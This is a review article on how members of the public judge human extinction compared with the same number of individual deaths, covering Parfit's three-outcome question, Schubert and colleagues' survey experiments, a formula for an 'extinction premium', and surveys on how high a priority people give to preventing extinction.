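# Public judgments of human extinction compared with the same number of individual deaths

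## What does it mean to say that extinction is worse than the deaths it causes?

Human extinction would mean that everyone alive, about eight billion people, dies and no later generations are born. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the loss of those generations makes extinction worse than the eight billion deaths alone. Psychologists have more recently asked the public this question, and economists face it when they try to value protection against nuclear war, engineered pandemics or advanced AI.

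The usual starting point is a short passage by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills all of them.

Parfit took it as obvious that peace is best, a war that kills 99% of people is worse, and the death of everyone is worst. He asked whether the first difference, between peace and the 99% war, is greater than the second, between the 99% war and the death of everyone. He wrote that most people believe the first is greater, but he thought the second was "very much greater". He offered no survey evidence for his claim about most people, and it went untested until Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public a version of the question.

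Parfit's own view rests on how much time may be left. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a single day, everything up to now would take up a fraction of a second. A war that kills 99% of people leaves survivors who can continue that history. Parfit noted that people with different values could agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, would regret the loss of all the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little for sums of happiness and a great deal for what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", meaning science, art and moral progress. They too would think most of the loss lies in the future, because the highest achievements in these areas would come in later centuries.

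A simpler view is that extinction is terrible because it kills everybody. A war that kills 99% of eight billion people kills 7.92 billion of them. Killing the rest adds 80 million deaths, about a hundredth as many, so on this view the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% is far larger than the difference between that war and extinction. People who reason this way still care about extinction, and it would be hard to tell them from Parfit in ordinary conversation. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic caused human extinction. Both might say yes, but one is thinking only of the suffering and the lives cut short, and would add that nobody is harmed by never existing, while the other is also thinking of the absence of everyone who would have lived later, which may be the worst part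 by far.

Some moral theories lead fairly directly to the deaths-only position. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would keep millions of people from ever existing, end rational life and civilization, bring pain or death to people who already exist, and involve psychological traumas. Contractualists hold, roughly, that acts are wrong when they break principles nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns argues that they can count only the pain, the deaths and the traumas as reasons.

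In a nuclear war that ended humanity, the deaths and the extinction would happen together, which makes the two losses easy to confuse. The American writer Jonathan Schell separated them in *The fate of the Earth* (1982) by imagining two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear holocaust kills most people, but a few million survive and their descendants perhaps repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilizes everyone but otherwise leaves them unharmed, so no one dies early but humanity gradually dies out. Anyone who finds the sterilization case terrible seems to believe that extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths, though they may instead be thinking of the grief of people who wanted children.

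In *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) estimated the size of that further loss. He assumed a steady population, lives of about 100 years, and a span of ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species. This gives some 500 trillion people still to come. He concluded that the stakes are a million times greater in extinction than in a nuclear war that kills "only" hundreds of millions. He counts a person who never exists as a loss equal to a death, which those who think only the deaths matter would deny.

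One can conclude that extinction involves a further loss without counting future lives. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. Extinction seems to be different because nobody is left afterwards. Some philosophers explain this loss by the good lives that would have followed, and others by the value of humanity itself, which they think people ought to conserve. A few doubt that there is a loss at all. In the last book he published in his lifetime, Parfit said only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people.

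### A formula for the two losses

Some notation helps to keep the deaths and the ending apart. Let N be the number of people alive and n the number that a catastrophe kills, and write D(n) for how bad the catastrophe is. Then:

D(n) = f(n), if n is less than N

D(N) = f(N) + E

The function f gives the badness of the deaths themselves, and E, the extinction premium, is how much worse extinction is than those deaths. The unit for both is the death of one person on its own, so f(1) = 1 and E is an equivalent number of deaths. E is zero for someone who thinks extinction is bad only because of the deaths. If the loss of each of Sagan's 500 trillion future people counts as much as a death, E is 500 trillion, more than 60,000 times the present population. On Benatar's view, E is negative. Torres describes the main disagreement as being about whether the curve of badness plateaus or skyrockets when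 the last person dies.

The formula also assumes that any catastrophe short of extinction leaves enough survivors for humanity to recover. Here, a near-extinction catastrophe is one that kills most people but leaves enough survivors for that recovery. A war whose survivors gradually died out would count as extinction, whatever its initial death toll.

Now suppose that every death counts the same, so that f(n) = n. In Parfit's example, with eight billion people alive, the first difference is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million deaths plus E. The second is greater only if E is more than 7.84 billion. So a person could believe that extinction is worse than its deaths by the equivalent of another seven billion deaths and still answer that the first difference is greater. A person's answer to Parfit's question shows only whether their E is above or below a high threshold. If the smaller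 catastrophe kills a share s of the population N, that threshold is (2s − 1) × N. Schubert and colleagues used 80% instead of 99%, which lowers the threshold to 4.8 billion. They describe people who pick the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The function f need not be a straight line. It might bend upward, so that each additional death matters more than the one before, or downward, so that each matters less. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that people value lives very differently from how they ought to. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) offers two models of how they ought to. One is a straight line, because every life has equal value. The other curves upward as a group or species nears extinction. Slovic reports that people's actual concern tends to rise steeply for the first life and soon level off, and that it sometimes even falls as the numbers rise.

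If f bends downward, each extra death can add very little. Suppose, for illustration, that f(n) is the square root of n. Eight billion deaths then weigh about as much as 89,000 deaths that happen singly, and the final 80 million add the weight of only about 450. For someone with this curve, the extra deaths between 99% and 100% would make almost no difference. The same person might still have an enormous E, because someone can care less and less about each extra victim and still care a great deal about whether humanity continues.

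An upward bend causes a different problem because it can be mistaken for a premium. Suppose that E is zero and f(n) is n raised to some power. In the 80% version of the question, any power above about 3.1 makes the second difference greater. In Parfit's 99% version, the power has to be about 69, which is implausible as a description of anyone's values. The 99% version is therefore better at distinguishing a premium from a gradual curve like this, but some people may doubt that the surviving 1% could recover. Neither version helps much with Slovic's upward curve if most of the rise comes just before extinction, because such a curve is nearly equivalent to a premium.

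Researchers therefore need different methods for the bend and for E. They can study the bend by comparing many deaths in one event with the same number spread over separate events, at scales far below extinction, where E plays no part. They can study E by varying whether humanity survives while keeping the number of deaths the same, or by asking people directly how many lives humanity's survival is worth.

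### Risks and money

Most real decisions concern events that may never happen. The expected deaths from a risk are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so a 1% chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected deaths as an event certain to kill 80 million. If f is straight and E is zero, the two are equally bad in expectation. A premium adds 1% of E to the gamble, or five trillion deaths using Sagan's 500 trillion, and nothing to the certain event. But an upward bend in f would also make the gamble worse, even without a premium. So a person who prefers the certain loss may be showing a premium or catastrophe aversion, which is a preference, when expected deaths are equal, for the risk whose deaths are less bunched together.

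Schell wrote in *The fate of the Earth* that the stake in extinction is "humanly speaking, infinite", and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity. He concluded that people should treat a mere possibility of extinction, morally, as they would a certainty. But an infinite premium would make a one-in-a-million risk exactly as bad as a 50% risk, so there would be no reason to spend anything on reducing the risk from 50% to one in a million. A very large but finite premium avoids this problem. As Torres notes, if risk is defined in the standard way, as probability times consequences, a small probability of extinction can still outweigh much more likely disasters.

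Governments that weigh the benefits of safety measures against their costs usually want the benefits expressed in money. Economists start from willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. They can sometimes infer it from behaviour, such as spending on smoke detectors. But people cannot buy a reduction in the chance of human extinction, so researchers have to estimate its value by asking them. A stated-preference study is a survey that infers values from hypothetical choices or payments. US federal agencies have used such surveys widely, partly because they can cover goods that are hard to study through behaviour, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on the Use of Stated Preference Methods*. The obvious weakness of these surveys is that respondents do not actually pay.

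Regulators compare deaths with costs using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people are willing to pay to reduce small risks. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people are each willing to pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $100 × 100,000, or $10 million, to prevent one expected death. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, in *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions*, gets $9 million from 10,000 people who would each pay $900 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk. For actual policy analysis, EPA (2024) recommends a central value of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars.

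EPA wants to keep people from misreading "value of a statistical life" as the value of a particular person's life. Nobody in the example said what they would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and the agency's rules typically change a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. For the question of extinction, the arithmetic matters more than the name, because an analyst who multiplies expected deaths by $10.7 million assumes that f is a straight line and that E is zero, perhaps without meaning to.

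### Badness, probability and priority

People can agree about how bad extinction would be if it happened, D(N), but disagree about how likely it is or how much society should do to prevent it. The priority prevention deserves, compared with other uses of the same money and attention, depends on how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and whether the effort would achieve anything.

Suppose one person has no extinction premium and puts the chance of extinction this century at 10%. Another puts the chance at 1% but has a premium of 72 billion deaths. If f is a straight line, both arrive at an expected badness of 800 million deaths. They might well give identical answers to a pollster who asked how high a priority prevention should be, even though they disagree about whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes.

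Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and colleagues, in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, examined these judgments separately in five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the very highest priority. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the deaths it causes could give the same two numbers if they also thought that little could be done about extinction or that other problems were more urgent. The gap between the numbers therefore doesn't show that people think extinction is only slightly worse.

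## Do people judge total destruction much worse than near-total destruction?

Most people surveyed judge human extinction to be worse than a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, but not much worse. As Parfit expected, they see a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead than between 80% dead and everyone dead. Almost all the direct evidence comes from one set of experiments by Schubert and colleagues, who also found that adding a few sentences about the future could reverse the majority view.

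### How bad people think extinction is

Before asking for any comparison, the researchers in Study 1 asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be "bad" or "not bad", and 78% chose "bad". On a scale from 1 ("definitely not bad") to 7 ("definitely bad"), the average answer was 5.6. People felt even more strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction, with an average of 6.0 out of 7.

Later surveys suggest that few of the 22% of people who did not call human extinction bad would welcome it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman and colleagues asked two US samples and one Chinese sample a similar question, but also let people answer "neither good nor bad". Between 21% and 27% took that option, 66% to 70% chose "bad", and fewer than 10% said extinction would be good. The neutral option probably explains some of the drop in "bad"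 answers from 78%, because people without a view no longer had to pick a side. One US sample also rated the badness of extinction from 1 to 7, again averaging 5.6.

Ratings like these cannot reveal an extinction premium. On a scale that ends at 7, "extremely bad", someone could give a 7 to both the death of everyone and a war that kills a quarter of humanity, even if they thought the first was worse. To find a premium, researchers have to ask people to compare catastrophes.

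### The three-outcome experiments

For Study 2a, Schubert and colleagues recruited British people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. After dropping those who failed an attention check or did not finish, they had 1,251 respondents, whom they divided at random into five groups. The control group considered three outcomes:

- A: no catastrophe happens.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the people in the world.
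- C: a catastrophe immediately kills all of them.

Respondents first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Only those who ranked A best and C worst then saw the outcomes again and judged which difference in badness was greater, between A and B or between B and C. People who chose the difference between B and C count as finding extinction uniquely bad.

The researchers made three changes to Parfit's wording. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations of its own, and they left out the nuclear war because they saw no reason to specify a cause. They also lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make it easier for people to believe that humanity could recover.

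Of the 257 people in the control group, 213 gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those 213, or 23%, found extinction uniquely bad.

Everyone who answered the second question had just ranked the death of all humans as the worst outcome. Most of them thought the first 80% of deaths adds more badness than the last 20% and the end of humanity combined. Futurism's *Endangered Species*, a news report on the study, wrongly described most people as more bothered by losing 80% of humanity than by losing all of it.

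The other four groups answered the same questions about altered outcomes:

- One group read about zebras instead of humans.
- Another read about a catastrophe that kills nobody but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- A third group read the control version plus a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. It explained that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. The researchers call this the salience condition.
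- The last group read that surviving humans would live for a very long time in a utopia, without wars, crime or depression. If 80% died, humanity would first recover to its original size and then enjoy the same future. If everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would disappear forever.

Schubert and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans (Study 2b), and ran the control and utopia versions with 196 students at the University of Oxford (Study 2c). In Study 3, they gave those two versions to 71 people who said their most important cause was reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction. The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

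| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Among the public and the students, every altered version differs significantly from the control except sterilization among Americans. It raised the share of Americans from 19% to 29%, just missing the usual cutoff for significance (p = 0.059). The data fit anything from almost no effect to a rise of about 20 percentage points, so this result is better read as imprecise than as evidence of no effect. Three of the test statistics printed for the British sample do not match the counts beside them, but recalculating them from the counts gives higher values, so the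 British differences remain significant.

### What an answer reveals

Let f(n) again be the badness of n deaths, N the number of people alive and E the extinction premium. The first difference is then f(0.8N) and the second is f(N) + E − f(0.8N), so a consistent respondent finds extinction uniquely bad only if:

E > 2f(0.8N) − f(N)

If every death counts the same, the right-hand side is 0.6N, or 4.8 billion deaths.

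So a majority choosing the first difference does not show that most people add no premium for extinction. The 77% of the British control group who chose it could include people whose premium is equivalent to four billion deaths, as well as people who think only the deaths matter.

Choosing the second difference is ambiguous too. A person with no premium could still choose it if f(n) is n raised to a power above about 3.1, because 0.8 raised to such a power is less than one half. But then a disaster that kills twice as many people is more than eight times as bad. Some people might accept that, but it is a strong view, so a premium seems the more likely explanation for most of the 23%.

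The threshold also changes if f curves the other way, so that each additional death adds less concern than the one before. Suppose again that f(n) is the square root of n. The deaths of 80% of humanity then weigh as much as 80,000 deaths that happen singly, and the deaths of all of humanity as much as about 89,400. The premium needed to choose the second difference is 2 × 80,000 − 89,400, or about 70,600. Answering "the first difference is greater" would therefore imply a premium below 70,600 deaths for this person, but below 4.8 billion for someone who counts every death equally. Converting these answers into a number of lives requires knowing how each respondent weighs very large death tolls.

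The utopia version allows a firmer conclusion because it describes a population of the present size that lives on for a very long time, which means far more than 4.8 billion future lives, all of them very good. A third of the Americans who answered still chose the first difference. If they count every present death the same and accepted the description, they must value a future life much less than a present one, or not at all.

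### Victims, the future and recovery

Schubert and colleagues think the majority view arises partly because people feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the immediate deaths, and partly because they neglect the long-term consequences. They think people's expectations about the quality of the future also matter.

The zebra and sterilization versions were meant to test how much sympathy for the victims matters. People presumably feel less for a zebra that dies than for a human who does, and less for someone who becomes sterile than for someone who is killed. In Britain, each change roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which is consistent with sympathy affecting the judgment. But people may also think about animals differently. Conservation campaigns have taught the public to worry about the survival of species, and people could apply this thinking to zebras without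 applying it to humans.

The sterilization version avoids that problem by keeping humans in the scenario. However, it mentions people who cannot have children, which hints at later generations, so it may have worked partly by drawing attention to the future.

In the version where nobody died, 53% of the Britons and 71% of the Americans still thought the first difference, from nobody sterile to 80% sterile, was worse than the second, from 80% to everybody. This is striking because, if becoming sterile is a tenth as bad as dying, the threshold for E falls from 4.8 billion deaths to 480 million. Sympathy for people who want children and can't have them might explain some of these answers. But it seems likely that many respondents put a low value on the existence of later generations, at least when no one reminds them of it.

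The main evidence for neglect is that a reminder raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50% in Britain, and from 19% to 39% in the US. In the talk *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) stressed that the reminder only pointed out what people could have worked out from the control version.

One objection is that people could tell from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted. After a quick reading of the paper, The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked whether the wording of the utopia version was "leading the witness" and whether people had been given reasonable alternative ways to think about the question. Schubert himself called the utopia version "a very strong manipulation" and said that a weaker one might not have persuaded as many people.

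The salience version is vulnerable to the same objection, because it asks people to consider the long-term consequences and then explains which outcome has the worst ones. A fairer test would include a matching reminder about the people who die. At the talk, an audience member asked Schubert whether the team had considered a prompt that emphasized suffering, and he said they had not. Without such a prompt, it is hard to know how much of the rise came from thinking about the future and how much from people giving the answer the wording suggested. Many people did not give that answer, though, since half of the Britons and 61% of the Americans chose the first difference despite the reminder.

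Doubt about recovery is a more serious rival. The control version never says that humanity would recover from losing 80% of its people. Let p be the chance that the survivors would eventually die out. The 80% catastrophe then carries a share p of the extinction premium. If every death counts the same, and leaving aside any later deaths among the survivors, the first difference becomes 0.8N + pE and the second becomes 0.2N + (1 − p)E. For p below one half, the second is greater only if:

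E > 0.6N / (1 − 2p)

If recovery is certain, the threshold for the premium is 4.8 billion deaths, as before. It rises to 9.6 billion if the survivors have a 25% chance of dying out, and to 24 billion if they have a 40% chance. At 50% or more, no premium is large enough. So someone who values humanity's future at trillions of lives but expects the survivors to die out should give the same answer as someone who puts no value on the future.

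This could explain much of the pattern in the results, because all four altered versions make recovery more believable. Respondents read in the reminder version that recovery is possible, and in the utopia version that it will happen. In the sterilization version, every farm, power station and hospital keeps running, and 20% of people can still have children. In the zebra version, people know that humans can protect the remaining zebras. In his talk, Schubert acknowledged that some respondents may believe humanity would not recover if 80% died.

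Doubt that humanity would recover is a plausible explanation for part of the majority, but the experiments cannot show how large a part. A catastrophe that killed 80% of people today would leave about 1.6 billion survivors, roughly the number of people alive in 1900. Anyone who works this out will probably expect humanity to carry on, though people who answer quickly may just picture a ruined world. The simplest test would be a version that promises recovery without mentioning a long or happy future, but none of the five versions does this.

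### Do people overlook future generations or not value them?

If people do neglect the future in the control version, they may have forgotten about it, or they may have thought about it and decided that it matters less than the deaths. The effect of the reminder suggests that some had forgotten. Other evidence is mixed.

In Study 1, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. On average, people leaned only slightly towards yes (4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7). Those who agreed more strongly tended to think extinction was worse, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.22). *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola and colleagues, 2022) found clearer support for the idea that future lives count. Its participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. Prompting them to reflect also made them more inclined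 to prefer the population with more total welfare.

Expectations about the quality of the future seem to matter more. The Americans in Study 1 thought the future would be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future also thought extinction would be worse (r = 0.51). In an earlier study that Schubert described in his talk, people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. He took this as fairly good news for anyone who wants the public to care more about extinction, because he thought it is easier to inform people about the future than to change a deeply held moral view. His argument assumes that their pessimism is mistaken. We also can't conclude from the correlation that pessimism causes people to mind extinction less. Someone who dislikes humanity might both expect a bad future and care little about extinction.

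The utopia result doesn't settle this either, because that version changes several things at once. It makes the future longer and happier, guarantees recovery, and mentions the loss of all knowledge and culture. Schubert and colleagues compared it with the salience version and concluded that the quality of the future affects people's judgments beyond the effect of thinking about the future. That is probably right, since the share rose by more than 25 points in both countries. But some people may have responded to the certainty of recovery, and others to the loss of culture, which Sidgwick would have counted among the "ideal goods".

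When researchers show people a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, people endorse reasons that concern the future. Coleman and colleagues found that the most strongly endorsed reasons were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who die. Parfit had reasons like the first two in mind. But people may agree with a listed reason that they would never have thought of themselves.

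### The people who gave other rankings

The percentages in the table include only respondents who ranked no catastrophe as best and total destruction as worst. This excludes 16% of the British sample across the five versions, 11% of the US sample, and 34 of the 99 Oxford students who saw the control version. Schubert, who put the figure at about 10% in his talk, said he wouldn't read much into these answers because online surveys always attract some that are hard to understand. That is reasonable for a tenth of an online sample, but a third of the Oxford students is too many to dismiss as noise.

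Even if every excluded person in the control version had found extinction uniquely bad, the share holding that view would rise only to 37% in Britain and 29% in the US, and a majority in both countries would still choose the first difference. Under the same assumption, the share among the Oxford students would rise to 59%, so most of them would no longer choose the first difference.

That assumption is extreme, and probably in the wrong direction. Three of the five rankings other than the expected one put the death of everyone as better than the death of 80%. A person might think this because the survivors would have terrible lives, or because the world would be better off without humans. People with these views don't find extinction uniquely bad, so counting them would lower the share who do. If none of the excluded people found extinction uniquely bad, the figures for the control version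 would be 19% in Britain, 16% in the US and 24% at Oxford.

The exclusions are also unlikely to have created the differences between versions. If every excluded person in the control version had found extinction uniquely bad, and every excluded person in the altered versions had not, the British share holding that view would be 37% in the control version and from 38% (sterilization) to 67% (utopia) in the altered versions. Under the same assumption, all four altered versions except sterilization would be above the control in the US, and utopia would be above the control at Oxford. Several of the gaps become small, but only under this implausible assumption.

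### People who have thought about it more

People devoted to reducing existential risk answered very differently. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through social media groups on the subject and through the Effective Altruism Newsletter. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the control version, which had no reminder or utopia, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. The utopia version made no significant difference.

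The researchers take this as evidence that their question measures something real, because people's answers match what they do in life. They also suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key reason why people take up this work. The influence could easily run the other way, since people in these groups often read Parfit and discuss his example, and some may have learned his answer after they joined. The gap between 86% and 23% is far too large to be chance, but a sample of 71 volunteers can't distinguish between these explanations.

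People who accept longtermism, the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, seem to differ from others in a similar way. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) write that most people think future extinction would be bad but tend to discount the needs, rights and welfare of future generations. People who embrace longtermism's main principles depart sharply from this tendency. This fits the two groups in Schubert's experiments, since almost anyone can agree that extinction is bad without giving much weight to the people who would have lived later.

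Schubert and colleagues also gave members of the public the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In both countries, people who scored higher were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that careful thought may lead people towards this judgment and intuition away from it.

The link is modest. The US odds ratio is 1.2, so if one person has a 25% chance of finding extinction uniquely bad, someone a step higher on the test might have a chance of about 29%. The paper gives a British odds ratio of 1.6, but the coefficient printed with it corresponds to about 1.16, so the British link was probably no stronger than the US one. The analysis also combines all five versions, and people who do well on the test may simply read more carefully and so take more notice of a reminder or a description of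 utopia. People who score well also differ from others in many ways, such as education, so the correlation does not show that thinking harder would change a person's mind.

### How settled the answers are

In a blog post about the paper, Schubert wrote that the public's views on the badness of extinction may be "relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about it. Comments in a 2018 survey support this. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* asked 395 Americans how likely human extinction was and how much the government should do about it. In a general feedback form at the end, about 49 people said they rarely or never think about the subject. The true number was probably much higher, since nobody had been asked about this.

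The control result is still a fair measure of how people answer when they first see the question, and the British and American results agree closely. But a short paragraph can double the 23%, so that figure isn't a reliable measure of the share of Britons who hold a considered view that extinction is uniquely bad.

Schubert and colleagues obtained the same majority in three samples and report that five supplementary studies support their findings, but no other team seems to have published a direct rerun of the three-outcome question. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues come closest, though Lucius Caviola worked on both papers. In those surveys, most people in the US and China called extinction bad. The surveys did not include a near-extinction catastrophe, so they can't show whether Chinese respondents would also choose the first difference. Respondents thought painful extinction was worse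 than painless extinction, but on average they considered even painless extinction bad.

The main experiments also use only one death toll short of extinction, 80%, so they can't show whether people think badness rises steeply over the last 20% of deaths or jumps when the last person dies. The Unjournal thinks Prolific is about the best source of participants available for work like this, but doubts that its users represent the British or American public. Only 35% of the British respondents were women, for example.

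Better samples may come from *The End of the World*, a project that the Oregon Research Institute began in May 2025. The institute plans nationally representative surveys and experiments on public views of extinction and of the catastrophes that could cause it. The project's description calls the existing scientific literature "scanty".

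## How much do people value humanity's survival apart from the lives saved?

Researchers do not seem to have asked people how many deaths humanity's survival is worth, so nobody can yet say how large the public's extinction premium is. They have asked how high a priority preventing extinction should be, whether adding happy people makes the world better, and whether a long future is better than a crowded one. The answers about priority are consistent with a premium of almost any size. The other answers suggest that many people care about humanity continuing as well as about the people who would die.

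### How high a priority people give to prevention

Most of the evidence on priority comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which covers five studies:

| Study | Participants | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 185 Americans, July 2022 | Estimate the chance of extinction, and say how high it would have to be for prevention to be society's very highest priority |
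| 1b | 143 people in China, February 2023 | Answer the same two questions in Mandarin |
| 2 | 251 Americans, March 2024 | Rank extinction prevention against seven other issues |
| 3 | 1,000 Americans, January 2023 | Set a threshold for extinction, in one group after setting one for the death of a city |
| 4 | 568 Americans, March 2023 | Estimate the chance and set a threshold, in one group after a short course on expected value |

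When people consider extinction on its own, they strongly support preventing it. In Study 1a, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the highest priority of governments and society. The median participant guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on this and thought it should spend 11%. Ninety-two percent believed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

Support looks weaker when people have to rank extinction against other issues. Participants in Study 2 ranked eight issues from 1 (most important) to 8. Healthcare came first, with an average rank of 2.6, followed by poverty (2.8), education (3.5), homelessness (4.2) and law and order (5.1). Extinction came sixth, at 5.3, ahead of transportation (5.9) and car crashes (6.7).

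Some people apparently ranked extinction near the top of the list and a larger number ranked it near the bottom, so sixth place was probably not the typical answer. The standard deviation for extinction was 2.7, the highest of any issue. It would have been about 2.3 if people had spread their answers evenly over the eight places, so the answers must have bunched towards the two ends.

Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Schubert and colleagues asked Americans to compare the importance of funding work on extinction risk with that of funding schools, health care, social security and other government programmes. The average answer was 5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equally important and 7 meant extinction work was much more important. In Studies 3 and 4, Coleman and colleagues asked people to weigh extinction prevention against five current issues on a scale from −3 to +3,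 where positive numbers favoured extinction prevention. The control group averaged +0.5 in Study 3 and −0.7 in Study 4. One possible reason for the difference is that all participants in Study 3 had just imagined a risk that would kill everyone on Earth.

So it is too simple to conclude that the public ranks extinction below ordinary problems. The Oregon Research Institute plans to ask about the opportunity costs of acting on extinction, including the effect on basic needs, and the answers may help settle the question.

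### Would someone who counts only deaths give the same ranking?

A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, or about four million a year over a century. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes. If better healthcare could prevent one in ten of those deaths, it would save six million people a year, more than removing the whole risk of extinction would. Someone who values humanity's survival only for the lives saved could therefore reasonably put healthcare first. Counting years of life instead of deaths would narrow the gap, because most people who die in a normal year are old, while extinction would also kill the young.

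The rest of the ranking is harder to explain by counting deaths. Murders kill fewer than half a million people a year worldwide, and homelessness surely kills far fewer than four million, but the participants ranked law and order and homelessness above extinction. They also thought it more important to improve transportation than to reduce car crashes, which kill over a million people a year. Even if they were thinking only of Americans, a 5% chance of losing all 340 million is 170,000 expected deaths a year, several times the number who die in crashes or murders in the US.

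People evidently did not rank the issues by the deaths at stake. Bad schools and homelessness are present problems that make lives worse without ending many of them. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than eight billion deaths could still rank these problems first, for those reasons or because they doubt that efforts to prevent extinction work. The ranking is therefore very weak evidence for or against the premium.

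### What the gap between 5% and 30% shows

The median estimate was 15% in China and 5% in America, and the median threshold was 40% in China and 30% in America. Neither difference was significant. For 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese, the threshold was higher than their estimate.

A high threshold does not have to mean a small premium. To see why, suppose that the best rival use of society's effort would prevent V deaths over the century, or do something equally good. Let r be the share of the extinction risk that the same effort could remove. As before, N is the number of people alive and E is the extinction premium. If someone simply compares expected benefits, prevention becomes the top priority once the probability of extinction reaches:

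q = V / (r × (N + E))

Suppose V is 2.4 billion deaths, or 24 million a year. A person with no premium who thinks society could remove the whole risk has a threshold of 2.4 / 8, or 30%. Another person has a premium of 72 billion deaths but thinks society could remove only a tenth of the risk. Their threshold is 2.4 / (0.1 × 80), also 30%, although they think extinction is ten times as bad as the first person does.

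The surveys do not give a precise value for r. People in Study 4 averaged 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether society could meaningfully reduce the risk this century. That is mild agreement, and "meaningfully" could mean a tenth of the risk or nearly all of it. In Study 2, people thought governments could do the most (5.8 out of 7) and ordinary citizens the least (3.0). Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that someone might believe reduction is possible in principle but doubt that anyone can find the right actions, or think that extinction is inevitable eventually.

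There is also reason to doubt that people worked out their thresholds in anything like this way. In Study 1a, 63% said that prevention should be the very highest priority, and 71% set a threshold above their own estimate of how likely extinction was. At least a third of the sample must have done both, which is inconsistent because their thresholds implied that extinction was too unlikely for prevention to come first. Some of them may simply have agreed with the statement about priority because it sounded worthy.

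People's estimates of extinction risk are not very stable either. The median of 5% is close to the 6% that Coleman and colleagues report from a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. The American averages were higher, at 20% in Study 1a and 15% in Study 2, because a minority gave very high numbers. In the control group of Study 4, the median was 12%, perhaps because the question listed nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics as examples, which may have made extinction easier to imagine. In an older study that the paper cites, only 3% of participants expected humanity to die out within 100 years. Participants in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* were nonetheless fairly confident in their estimates.

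### Attempts to change people's minds

If people put other issues first because they think extinction is too unlikely, lowering their threshold should make them prioritize prevention more. Coleman and colleagues tested this in Study 3. Before setting a threshold for extinction, one group set a threshold for a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The researchers expected this to make people notice how much more is at stake in extinction.

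It seems to have worked. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group, and the share of people whose threshold was above their own estimate was 63%, compared with 75%. But people gave extinction only slightly more priority over the five other issues (0.64, compared with 0.54, on the scale from −3 to +3), and the difference was not significant.

The researchers take this as some evidence that people do not base their priorities on such thresholds. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the share of people whose own numbers would justify top priority rose by only about 12 percentage points. If those additional people had each moved up a full point on the scale and nobody else had moved, the average would have risen by 0.12. The observed rise was 0.10, so the result is about as consistent with a small effect as with no effect.

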